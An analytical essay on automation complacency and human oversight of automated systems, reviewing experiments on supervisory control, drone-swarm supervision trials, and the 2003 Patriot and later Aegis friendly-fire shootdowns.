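If people watch a machine less when it does more, they should also cope less well when it breaks down. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them wrote with another colleague. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage of a task, or if it also took over later stages, for example by selecting an action as well as analysing information.

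The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which would be +1 if every step up in automation went with better results and −1 if every step went with worse ones. The average was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked. For performance after it broke down and people had to take over, the average was −0.34, based on nine of the experiments. People's awareness of what the system was doing also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average of −0.29. Tau measures how consistently results change, so these figures do not measure how much worse people became.

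The most striking result concerned the difference between software that only analyses information and software that also selects an action. Across six experiments that compared the two, the tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but the published table implies that only two of the six measured this performance. The result would matter a great deal for weapons, because a program that proposes a target is selecting an action. A drop in performance is plausible, since people who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation, but two experiments cannot establish it.

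Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. The operators ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at handling a failure, and their awareness of the situation improved on the researchers' measure.

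Wickens and colleagues objected that the simulator study had tested the failure of a valve while the support system kept working. They argued that a system that helps people manage faults was unlikely to make them worse at managing one. They also pointed out that the study was small and had not measured routine performance, and that operators' ratings of how out of touch they felt with the process had followed the predicted pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), maintaining that the effect has little proven relevance to complex work.

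The objection about the valve seems logically sound to me, and it means the nuclear study provides little evidence about what happens when the support system itself is wrong. But evidence for the other side is still missing. Wickens and colleagues concede that few studies of real operators existed in 2013, when they collected their material, and they consider the question of real workplaces open.

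### Later evidence from cars and clinics

Since then, millions of people have become supervisors of partly automated cars. The car steers and controls its speed, and the driver has to keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed. Some found that the automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental work, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Some also reported that drivers looked away from the road much more often while the system was on. Unlike the 1993 volunteers, drivers can choose whether to take on a second task, such as reading a message, and they risk their own lives if they get it wrong.

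Medical software that assesses images is closer to a targeting aid, because a person can examine the same image. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported that wrong recommendations from a decision support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the system. This agrees with the finding that experts are also susceptible, but suggests that expertise gives some protection when experts can judge the same evidence independently.

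Neither result measures how people check the AI systems of 2026. Unlike a gauge that shows "OK", a language model can explain its answer at length. The explanation might help someone find a mistake, or it might persuade them that a wrong answer is right. Measuring the share of errors that people miss therefore requires testing the particular system with the people who will use it.

### Counting the errors that get through

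That share is only half of what decides how much harm gets through. The other half is how often the machine goes wrong:

uncaught errors = failure rate × share of failures missed

The share missed is calculated only over cases where the machine fails, so it already accounts for the tendency of people and machines to err on the same cases, which Ghanem's formula describes. The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration.

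| System | Errors in 1,000 cases | Share people miss | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Slightly better | 50 | 70% | 35 |
| Much better | 20 | 70% | 14 |

People catch only 30 per cent of the much better system's errors, compared with 70 per cent of the old system's, but fewer than half as many get through. Even if people stopped checking altogether, 20 errors would get through, compared with 30 under the old system. The slightly better system makes half as many errors as the old one, but people relax so much that more errors get through than before. A new system reduces uncaught errors only if its failure rate falls by a larger factor than the share of errors people miss rises.

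A system therefore can't be judged by its detection rate or its failure rate alone. Real data from the 1999 experiment illustrate this, since the students caught fewer of the difficult events with the aid but still did better overall.

Three complications matter more in war than in a flight simulator. First, a faster system may handle more cases. If the much better system in the table processed 5,000 cases in the time the old one took for 1,000, 70 errors would get through instead of 30, although each case would be safer. Second, errors differ in severity, but the wrong vehicle and the wrong apartment building each count as one in the formula. Third, people who check a system sometimes overrule it when it is right, and the formula omits these mistakes. A commander deciding whether a check is worth having would need to count them too.

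### Complacent compared with what?

An operator with three tasks cannot look at everything at once, and it is reasonable to look less at the one that a machine usually handles. If the machine is right 999 times in 1,000, an operator who checks it constantly will do their other work badly for little gain. The word "complacency" sounds like an accusation, and blaming the operator can lead an organisation to the wrong remedy, such as another training course when the problem is too many screens.

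Missing a failure does not prove that someone checked too little. In the 1993 task, a fault lasted ten seconds. A person who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds and recognised every fault they saw would still miss half of the faults, because those would begin and end between glances.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than they ought to, and that this requires working out the best rate first. In a simple version, a check is worth making if

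failure rate × chance that the check catches a failure × cost of an uncaught failure > cost of the check

Suppose, again for illustration, that a system fails in 2 per cent of cases and a check catches half of its failures. Each check then has a 1 per cent chance of preventing an error, so it is worth making if the harm from the error would be more than 100 times the burden of the check. An error that leaves a fuel tank slightly low may not justify a check. An error that would kill a family almost certainly justifies a two-minute check, unless the delay puts other lives at risk.

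The researchers in the 1993 experiment did not calculate how often participants should ideally check the gauges, and they had told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, tracking and fuel management. Still, one result is evidence against the idea that the participants who missed more failures had set sensible priorities. Those whose computer varied in reliability caught far more failures, with no significant loss in tracking or fuel management. If the extra checking did not worsen their performance on those tasks, the others could have done it too. However, with so few participants, a small loss could have gone unnoticed, and the researchers had not told participants how to weigh missed gauge failures against poor fuel management.

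Even an exact calculation of how often to check depends on whose interests it includes. An officer who checks a recommended target spends time and effort and perhaps faces impatient superiors, but the people near the target suffer most of the harm from a missed error. The rate of checking that suits the officer and the headquarters could therefore be far too low for those people.

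## One operator supervising several drones

Deciding how often to check a machine gets harder when one person supervises several. Air forces want this arrangement partly because they are short of both aircraft and pilots. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) describes a growing worry in the US and Europe that air forces, having cut their fleets to save money, would have too few fighter jets for a war against a country such as China. Predator and Reaper drones would not fill the gap, because they depend on long-distance links that an enemy can disrupt. When they flew over Afghanistan and Iraq, nobody contested the sky. *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command* (Roza) adds that the US Air Force has a persistent shortage of pilots. Cheaper drones that mostly fly themselves would give air forces more aircraft without requiring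 more crews.

The software plans routes, steers the drones, and follows targets once someone has identified them. The supervisor decides where to search, identifies what the drones have found, accepts or edits the plan, and approves the use of weapons. On a long patrol, this may take only a few minutes in several hours, so the supervisor is likely to be bored. A fighter pilot supervising drones has to do the same work while flying a jet and avoiding attack, and is likely to be overloaded.

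### Four hours with little to do

Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, studied boredom in supervisors at Mary Cummings's laboratory at MIT. Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures left complete data for only 30. Each supervised four unmanned vehicles for four hours on a mission to find, track and destroy targets. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets, and one became findable at the start of each hour, which the participants did not know. Every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group, the planning software prompted them to review a new plan. They sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, their phones and a spare monitor connected to the internet.

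The mission required the operators to be busy for 1.9 per cent of the time, or about four and a half minutes. They were busy for 11.4 per cent, or 27 minutes, because they ordered extra searches, asked for new plans and edited targets they had already identified. How often the software prompted them made no significant difference to this total.

Hart also classified their attention from video. On average they spent 34 per cent of the session only watching or using the display, and 22 per cent watching it while they ate, fidgeted or talked. For the other 44 per cent they were not watching, and were mostly reading, doing homework or on their phones. One person slept for nearly half an hour. Undivided attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

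Distraction did not reliably ruin performance. The table compares four of the eight best performers with the average for everyone.

| Rank | Watching only | Watching while doing something else | Not watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| Second | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Sixth | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| Seventh | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| Average of all 30 | 34% | 22% | 44% |

The winner, a 19-year-old student, sat in a silent room and hardly looked away from the screen. The runner-up spent about two hours in a heated political debate but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Whenever he did, his debate opponent turned to a project on her laptop, and she did not finish among the top eight. Across the whole group, people who watched more tended to do better, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hart singled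 out the top eight after seeing the scores, so some of their habits may have had nothing to do with their success.

The extra work people made for themselves had mixed effects. Participants who used the system more were faster to find and destroy targets. But the software tracked targets less well when people kept interrupting it, and the busiest participants gave less accurate answers to headquarters' questions about the mission.

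Targets in this simulation did not vanish if nobody found them within a minute, so a distracted person who looked up regularly lost little. Hart also scored people on how quickly they did their own part, not on whether they caught the planner's mistakes. The results therefore show that a distracted person can get through the work, but not that they would notice when the machine has gone wrong.

The spread of the scores may matter more than the average. The long, quiet mission produced both the best and the worst results when compared with an earlier study, in which people did a busier version for ten minutes. More than a third of Hart's participants destroyed both enemy targets, while five of the 30 destroyed neither in four hours.

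### Two hours of checking recommendations

A simulation published in 2018 came closer to testing whether supervisors catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers at the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory had 131 psychology students each supervise four simulated drones for two hours. Something needed a response about twice a minute. In the two most important tasks, the software made a recommendation about a picture from a drone, and the student had 20 or 30 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. One task was to count green diamonds among other symbols. The other was to check whether the software had correctly marked the enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones, and then authorise or refuse a strike. The software was right 87 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent of the time for the other.

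Students with the more reliable software were more accurate on both tasks. Accuracy at counting diamonds held up fairly well in the second hour, but accuracy on the tanks fell. In the sixth quarter-hour, it was about one standard deviation below its starting level in both groups. In the seventh, it had largely recovered in the group with the more reliable software but had fallen to two standard deviations below in the other. Both groups were back to their starting level in the last 15 minutes.

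The researchers suggest that the students made a final effort because they could see the drones nearing the end of their routes. If so, tired supervisors can still do the work but stop trying as hard, which fits the large fall in how engaged the students said they felt. But each quarter-hour contained only seven to nine pictures of each kind, so a few hard ones could also have changed the scores.

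The researchers measured dependence on the software as the share of its recommendations that a student confirmed. This share was far higher in the group with reliable software. That alone doesn't show complacency, because a student who checked perfectly would have agreed 87 per cent of the time with the reliable software and 60 per cent of the time with the unreliable software. The researchers had expected students to depend on the software more as they tired, but on the tank task students depended on it less over time, especially when it was unreliable. Compared with how often the software was right, students agreed with it too often at first and too rarely by the end.

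One possible reason is that weighing the software's advice had become one more chore, so they ignored it and guessed. A tired supervisor may therefore rely on the software too little, rather than too much, as people usually fear. On this task, that could mean authorising a strike that the software had correctly advised against.

### A simulation without complacency

Automation did not make people slower to notice failures in an FAA study, although the researchers had expected it to. In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, Williams (2012) had 32 people, half of them qualified pilots, supervise one simulated aircraft for about 40 minutes. Half entered each change of heading and altitude themselves, and the other half watched the aircraft follow its route. Four times, either the engine or the heading control failed. The relevant number on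 the display turned red, and the person had to press a recovery button. The level of automation had no significant effect on how people responded to engine failures, and it did not make them worse at spotting other air traffic.

This deserves some weight because Williams compared more automation with less. Hart varied how often the software prompted people, and the Florida researchers varied how reliable it was, so neither can show that people would have done better if they had done more of the work themselves. But Williams's groups were small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

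Williams wondered whether the flight was too short for complacency to develop, but pointed out that it had appeared within 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. The work may also have been too simple, since people in the 1993 experiment had two demanding tasks to do while monitoring the gauges. Flying experience is a less likely explanation, since pilots and non-pilots responded to engine failures about equally well.

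How visible the failures were probably matters more than any of these. Williams's simulation showed failures in red, so even a person who had stopped checking would probably see them. In 1993 the "OK" light stayed on when the computer missed a fault, and in Florida a wrong recommendation looked like a right one. Williams measured how people react to a warning, but complacency does most harm when there is none, as when a program identifies the wrong vehicle with high confidence.

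### Drones that fly with a fighter

The US Air Force is now starting to have pilots supervise drones from their own aircraft. It intends to field 500 of these new drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, by 2032, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. In October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed one in flight. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, compares the pilot to a quarterback, who calls the plays in American football. The pilot gave broad instructions, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres the drone performed.

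Supervising one drone is an easier test than supervising several, which is what the plans call for. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, envisaged up to five drones for each fighter. In January 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reported that the Air Force believed one fighter could control more drones than it had previously thought, though the number is classified.

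The same type of drone also fired a live missile in 2026, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that the decision to release a weapon will remain exclusively with a human operator. A general quoted in the statement describes the drone carrying out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". These are compatible, because the pilot can approve a shot and leave the rest to the drone. But the promise does not cover how long the pilot has to look or what the display shows, so a pilot could satisfy it by approving a shot after a glance.

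Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes collaborative combat aircraft from concept to combat readiness* describes a test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in which two fighters worked with two XQ-58 drones against simulated opponents, mainly so that the testers could study the pilots' workload and awareness. Hodges, in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, describes what seems to be the same exercise, but with each fighter controlling two drones. The drones had to request permission before every simulated shot. The team produced recommendations on how a cockpit should display the drones' current and planned actions, but neither account gives measurements of workload or awareness. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that in another exercise, at Creech,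 an experimental unit assessed procedures for servicing, refuelling, arming and relaunching the drones.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) asked five military helicopter pilots in a German simulator to assign tasks to between two and seven drones on a map. Occasionally a message told the pilot to look at a particular drone, and cameras measured how long the pilot's eyes took to find it. The median was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. Shillig and colleagues had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven drones, but conclude that they lose track beyond two. The data are too thin to support that conclusion, because none of the differences was statistically significant and the median was lower with four drones than with three.

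The mistakes in that experiment are more informative than the averages. When pilots were unsure, they often looked first at the wrong drone, typically one they had just been dealing with. On a map, this delayed them by a fraction of a second. The consequences could be worse if a pilot approved a shot while thinking of a different aircraft. The pilots had no flying to do, so the experiment probably understates the difficulty.

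Enemark argues that a pilot in combat may be unable to supervise armed drones properly. A pilot flying near a drone does get its video, and can send it a command, a few seconds sooner than a crew on another continent, which might be enough to stop a strike when a civilian appears. But Enemark considers human control meaningful only if the person has time to override the software before it does harm. In a fast fight, the software might list an airliner as a target after wrongly tagging it as an enemy, and the pilot might miss the error in the rush. Pilots with too much information may feel they have no choice but to trust the software, which Enemark does not regard as control.

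The reasoning is sound, but it describes a risk that the public trials have not tested. It also applies mainly to drones that select targets, because a drone that flies ahead as a decoy needs much less checking. Some practical evidence of overload comes from October 2025, when an F-22 pilot controlled a drone with a tablet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air* reports that an executive at the drone's manufacturer admitted how hard it is to manage a drone while flying a jet and operating its weapons. By February 2026 the company had replaced the tablet with software running on the fighter.

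In Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, panel members said that pilots working with the drones at first demanded as much information and control as possible, then asked for less as repeated practice gave them confidence. The pilots may have learned which information matters, or they may have begun to check less, as people did in the 1993 experiment after repeated success with a consistent machine. A pilot's growing confidence would feel the same in both cases.

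### Remedies and their measured effects

After Hart's study, the MIT laboratory tried to turn the habit of the debater who came second into a design. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students each complete two four-hour sessions. In one session, chimes in their headphones reminded them to look at the screen. The chimes became more and less frequent in a regular cycle, regardless of what was happening in the mission. The chimes did not significantly change the students' scores or how the students divided their attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some students found it confusing to be told to pay attention when they already were.

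The experiment was a poor test of a cure for distraction because the students were distracted only 12 per cent of the time. Attention rose and fell with the chimes in only one of the nine students, the most distracted. He scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them, but his own score was lower with them. Mkrtchyan and colleagues think the chimes may help people like him, but one person is weak evidence for that. They also swapped two of the debater's figures, reporting that he was distracted 45 per cent of the time and attentive 37 per cent, which made his habit look more remarkable than it was.

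Alarms tied to a real event work better. In Williams's simulation, a quarter of the people without sound failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds, while everyone with sound responded in time. Those with sound could also hear the engine, so the alarm may not fully explain the difference. It may also have discouraged pilots from acting before a warning. Three of the eight pilots without sound noticed the heading drifting and pressed the button before any warning appeared, but none of the pilots with sound did. Some participants had visibly spotted the problem but waited, with the cursor over the button, for the warning to confirm it.

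A more selective approach is to prompt people only when they have missed something. In one experiment, 25 military students supervised a simulated intelligence task with a tool that tracked their gaze and highlighted critical changes they had not looked at. Their performance improved significantly, and in interviews they described the tool as unobtrusive. Unlike the MIT chimes, it did not interrupt people who were already paying attention, which may be why it helped. However, people who looked longer and more often at the critical areas tended to perform worse, which is a reason not to treat looking as proof of understanding.

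Automation could also adapt to the person's workload. Britain's planned Tempest fighter will reportedly have sensors in the pilot's helmet, so that software can take over if the pilot is overwhelmed or unconscious. The Florida researchers thought that monitoring operators for stress and fatigue might be useful, but noted that nobody had yet established reliable signs of stress. Such a system would also take over more of the work just when the pilot is least able to check it, which may be acceptable for keeping the aircraft level but much less so for selecting targets.

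A bored supervisor needs more to do. Hart's participants made work for themselves unprompted, so they would probably have accepted more. But the work they invented interfered with the software's tracking, so designers would have to give people tasks that help the mission, such as identifying what a camera has found.

Choosing different operators is a less promising remedy. Six of the eight best performers in Hart's study had military experience, compared with 43 per cent of all participants, but personality did not predict performance in the Florida simulation. In the study with chimes, the best and worst performers were equally prone to boredom.

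Air forces have also used drugs to keep pilots alert. The Royal Air Force gave crews amphetamines in the Second World War, and the US Air Force later authorised modafinil. Enemark points out that supervising several drones takes more than staying awake, and considers whether devices that connect the brain directly to the drones could help pilots intervene faster. Enemark rejects these devices, partly because pilots who experienced the software's output as their own thought might no longer be able to question it. No experiment has yet tested whether this happens to pilots operating armed drones.

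Faster connections and better prompts also do little to reveal the software's own mistakes. A tool that tracks the pilot's eyes can point out an unread message or a drone that has stopped moving, because the software can detect both. But if the software has tagged an airliner as an enemy aircraft, nothing will prompt it to alert the pilot to the mistake.

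## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three people. Both aircraft were returning from missions. The operators had the authority to prevent each launch, but their equipment showed an incoming enemy missile.

### From radar track to launch

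A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, in which two operators ran the air battle in 2003. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Each moving object the radar follows appears on the operators' screens as a track. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the evidence used to identify a track: its location and speed, its electronic emissions, and its response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio challenge that a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Operators can weigh this evidence themselves or let the computer classify the track.

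The computer also ranks the threats for the operator, who approves each launch in semi-automatic mode but can only veto it in automatic mode. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, but the Army adopted Safeguard's logic, which gave operators few opportunities to influence it. When Patriot entered service in 1984, official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and by 2002 automatic was the Army's default.

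### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the second of a pair of Tornados was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them on their radar display. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

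The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study of how the Army had handled human factors in the system. The British figure is probably better, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions the Tornado only in passing, as an example of how little time crews can have to decide.

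In the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, which suggests that the battery was in semi-automatic mode. CSET reports that some of the 2003 incidents happened in this mode, with an operator approving the launch. Both national inquiries found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) adds that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

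### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. Units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode, so it could select a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, near Karbala as he was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries. Published accounts differ on how the shootdown happened.

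The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's version of events. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading towards them. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered two launches.

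In Hawley's 2017 version, electromagnetic interference, not White's aircraft, created the track of a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the director had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot missile switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

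Hawley's version explains more, since the Central Command summary left out how operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile. An account by Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, also supports it. In the text reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Riggs describes crews seeing ballistic missiles that sometimes did not exist and wondering whether the computer had displayed them in error. However, Hawley wrote in his own 2007 study that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to the official version.

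Under either account, the second battery was a poor check on the first because it used the same kind of radar and the same software. Whatever caused an error in one battery could also cause an error in the other. Ghanem's formula describes this kind of linked error.

The accounts also differ on the human's role. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites both shootdowns as cases in which humans were in the loop. That fits an account in which someone ordered a launch. But if Hawley is right, the director gave an order without knowing it would cause a launch, and nobody decided to fire.

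### Software, equipment and crew

The software's part in the Tornado's loss is fairly clear. Its programmers had based the criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, making them so broad that an aircraft descending to land met them. The Ministry of Defence thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. US batteries fired in 11 engagements during the war, nine of them against real ballistic missiles. The Tornado was the only track they fired on as an anti-radiation missile. Earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that the developers had not fully fixed the problem and that the Army had not included it in operators' training.

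Identification failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested it successfully before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any challenges during the mission. The airmen had a procedure for flying with a broken transponder, but no reason to use it. The battery's equipment for encrypted challenges worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft flying nearby.

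The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had made the effort to fix it. Better transponders might not have saved White if the original track was false, because neither a false missile track nor a real missile would reply to an IFF query.

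The crew's part is harder to judge. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, later complained of operators' "lack of vigilance". That doesn't describe this crew well, because they noticed the track and challenged it, whereas people in the 1993 complacency experiment missed faults visible on their screens.

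The crew's check was weaker than it seemed because the software already counted the lack of an IFF reply as evidence of a hostile missile. When the crew treated the missing reply as confirmation, they counted the same evidence twice.

The British board concluded that a transponder reply would have prevented the shootdown, that a delay probably would have, and that a fuller picture would have made it less likely. All three conclusions can be true at once, so the blame cannot be divided into shares among these causes.

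### Trusting a system that is nearly always right

Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per sortie or per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. Many of those flights never came near a battery, so this figure understates the error rate. Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Operators' daily experience reflects the rate per sortie, because almost every aircraft passes without incident, but the rate per engagement matters more to someone who is about to fire.

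Both figures can be true because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very small rate of misclassification produced a noticeable share of false targets. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles it engaged caused damage or casualties. But the board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to these conditions and better suited to heavy missile attacks.

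In 2004, Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how the Army had got into this position. His email described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. It concluded that designers had automated functions without working out what remained for people to do or whether they could do it, which is close to Bainbridge's argument about chemical plants. The Army had then made the remaining job harder by reducing its crews' experience and training after 1991. Its own board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training.

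The team described the operators' behaviour as automation bias, but held the people who designed the system and trained its users mostly responsible. Hawley thinks that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is set to. Hawley also doubts that any training can make people reliable at monitoring such systems.

In a 1992 paper, Hawley had already warned against using Patriot in automatic mode, so this diagnosis was not just hindsight. A member of the Army's investigating team later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But Hawley accepts that human factors specialists are good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make and very weak at predicting when or how often. A commander therefore could not have judged from the 1992 paper whether the risk was worth taking.

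### Little time for moral judgement

The Predator crew over Uruzgan had hours to consider who was in the vehicles, while the Patriot crew had a minute at most and saw a symbol that did not show there were two people aboard the aircraft. Even a highly conscientious operator could do little moral reasoning in that time. Requiring consent for each launch would not give operators more time, because a missile arrives just as quickly in semi-automatic mode. Waiting also carries a moral risk, since a real missile could kill the crew or the soldiers they are protecting.

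Other people had far longer than the operators to think about the risk to friendly aircrew. They chose the classification criteria, planned the return routes and decided how to train the operators. The Ministry of Defence noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the young operators responsible.

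### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships against aircraft and missiles, has much the same modes as Patriot and can identify tracks, recommend targets and fire without human input. CSET compares the two systems to show how an organisation can change the operator's role without changing the technology much. The Army's guidance and training for Patriot favoured the computer's judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and recommended sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, though, it told sailors to assume the contact was hostile, which is roughly what the Patriot crew did.

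Relying more on people can also lead to errors. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The crew might have held its fire if it had trusted the computer more.

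In December 2024, after CSET had made its comparison, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's IFF had been malfunctioning for weeks and that its data link with other ships and aircraft often failed. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over and did not know about the IFF fault. The returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, despite several other signs that they were friendly. The cruiser also fired at a second jet, but that missile deactivated before impact.

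In findings quoted by Janes, the Navy cited too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that colleagues did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. More people therefore help only if they know what is broken and speak up. The Navy also spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), so it did not regard the problem as purely human.

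These cases show that doctrine affects which mistakes are likely. Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, while the crew of the Vincennes overrode a correct one. The cases do not establish which service has the safer approach, because the accidents are few, nobody has compared them with the number of tracks each system handled, and a warship has more people available than a Patriot van.

### What the Army changed

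Immediately after White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement. Later changes gave operators more control and aimed to make them better at using it. The table draws on Hawley's two studies and his 2011 Armed Forces Journal article, *Not by widgets alone*.

| Change | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
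| Air Force approval for every launch | Bring in a wider view of the airspace | No more Patriot launches in the 2003 war, but no more ballistic missiles to fire at either |
| "Weapon Safe" setting | Require an operator's consent without putting launchers on standby | Crews needed further training to use it |
| Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the control room of an Aegis cruiser | Replace decisions by two people in a van | In a 2006 test, mistaken engagements remained frequent |
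| Training on cases like those of 2003 | Teach crews to question a classification | By 2017 training was not substantially longer |
| Trial of intensive practice with expert instructors | Develop judgement as well as routine | Good results, but the Army mainly adopted the equipment |

The lack of further shootdowns in 2003 is little evidence of whether the first change worked, because the batteries had no targets left. Hawley also considers Air Force approval impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone could obtain it.

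The 2006 test is more informative because it included new software meant to fix the problems of 2003. Crews still fired on friendly aircraft far too often, and tracks still dropped out or became confused with one another. But the unit had not reached its training goals before the test began, so the results do not show whether better-trained crews would have done well with the new design.

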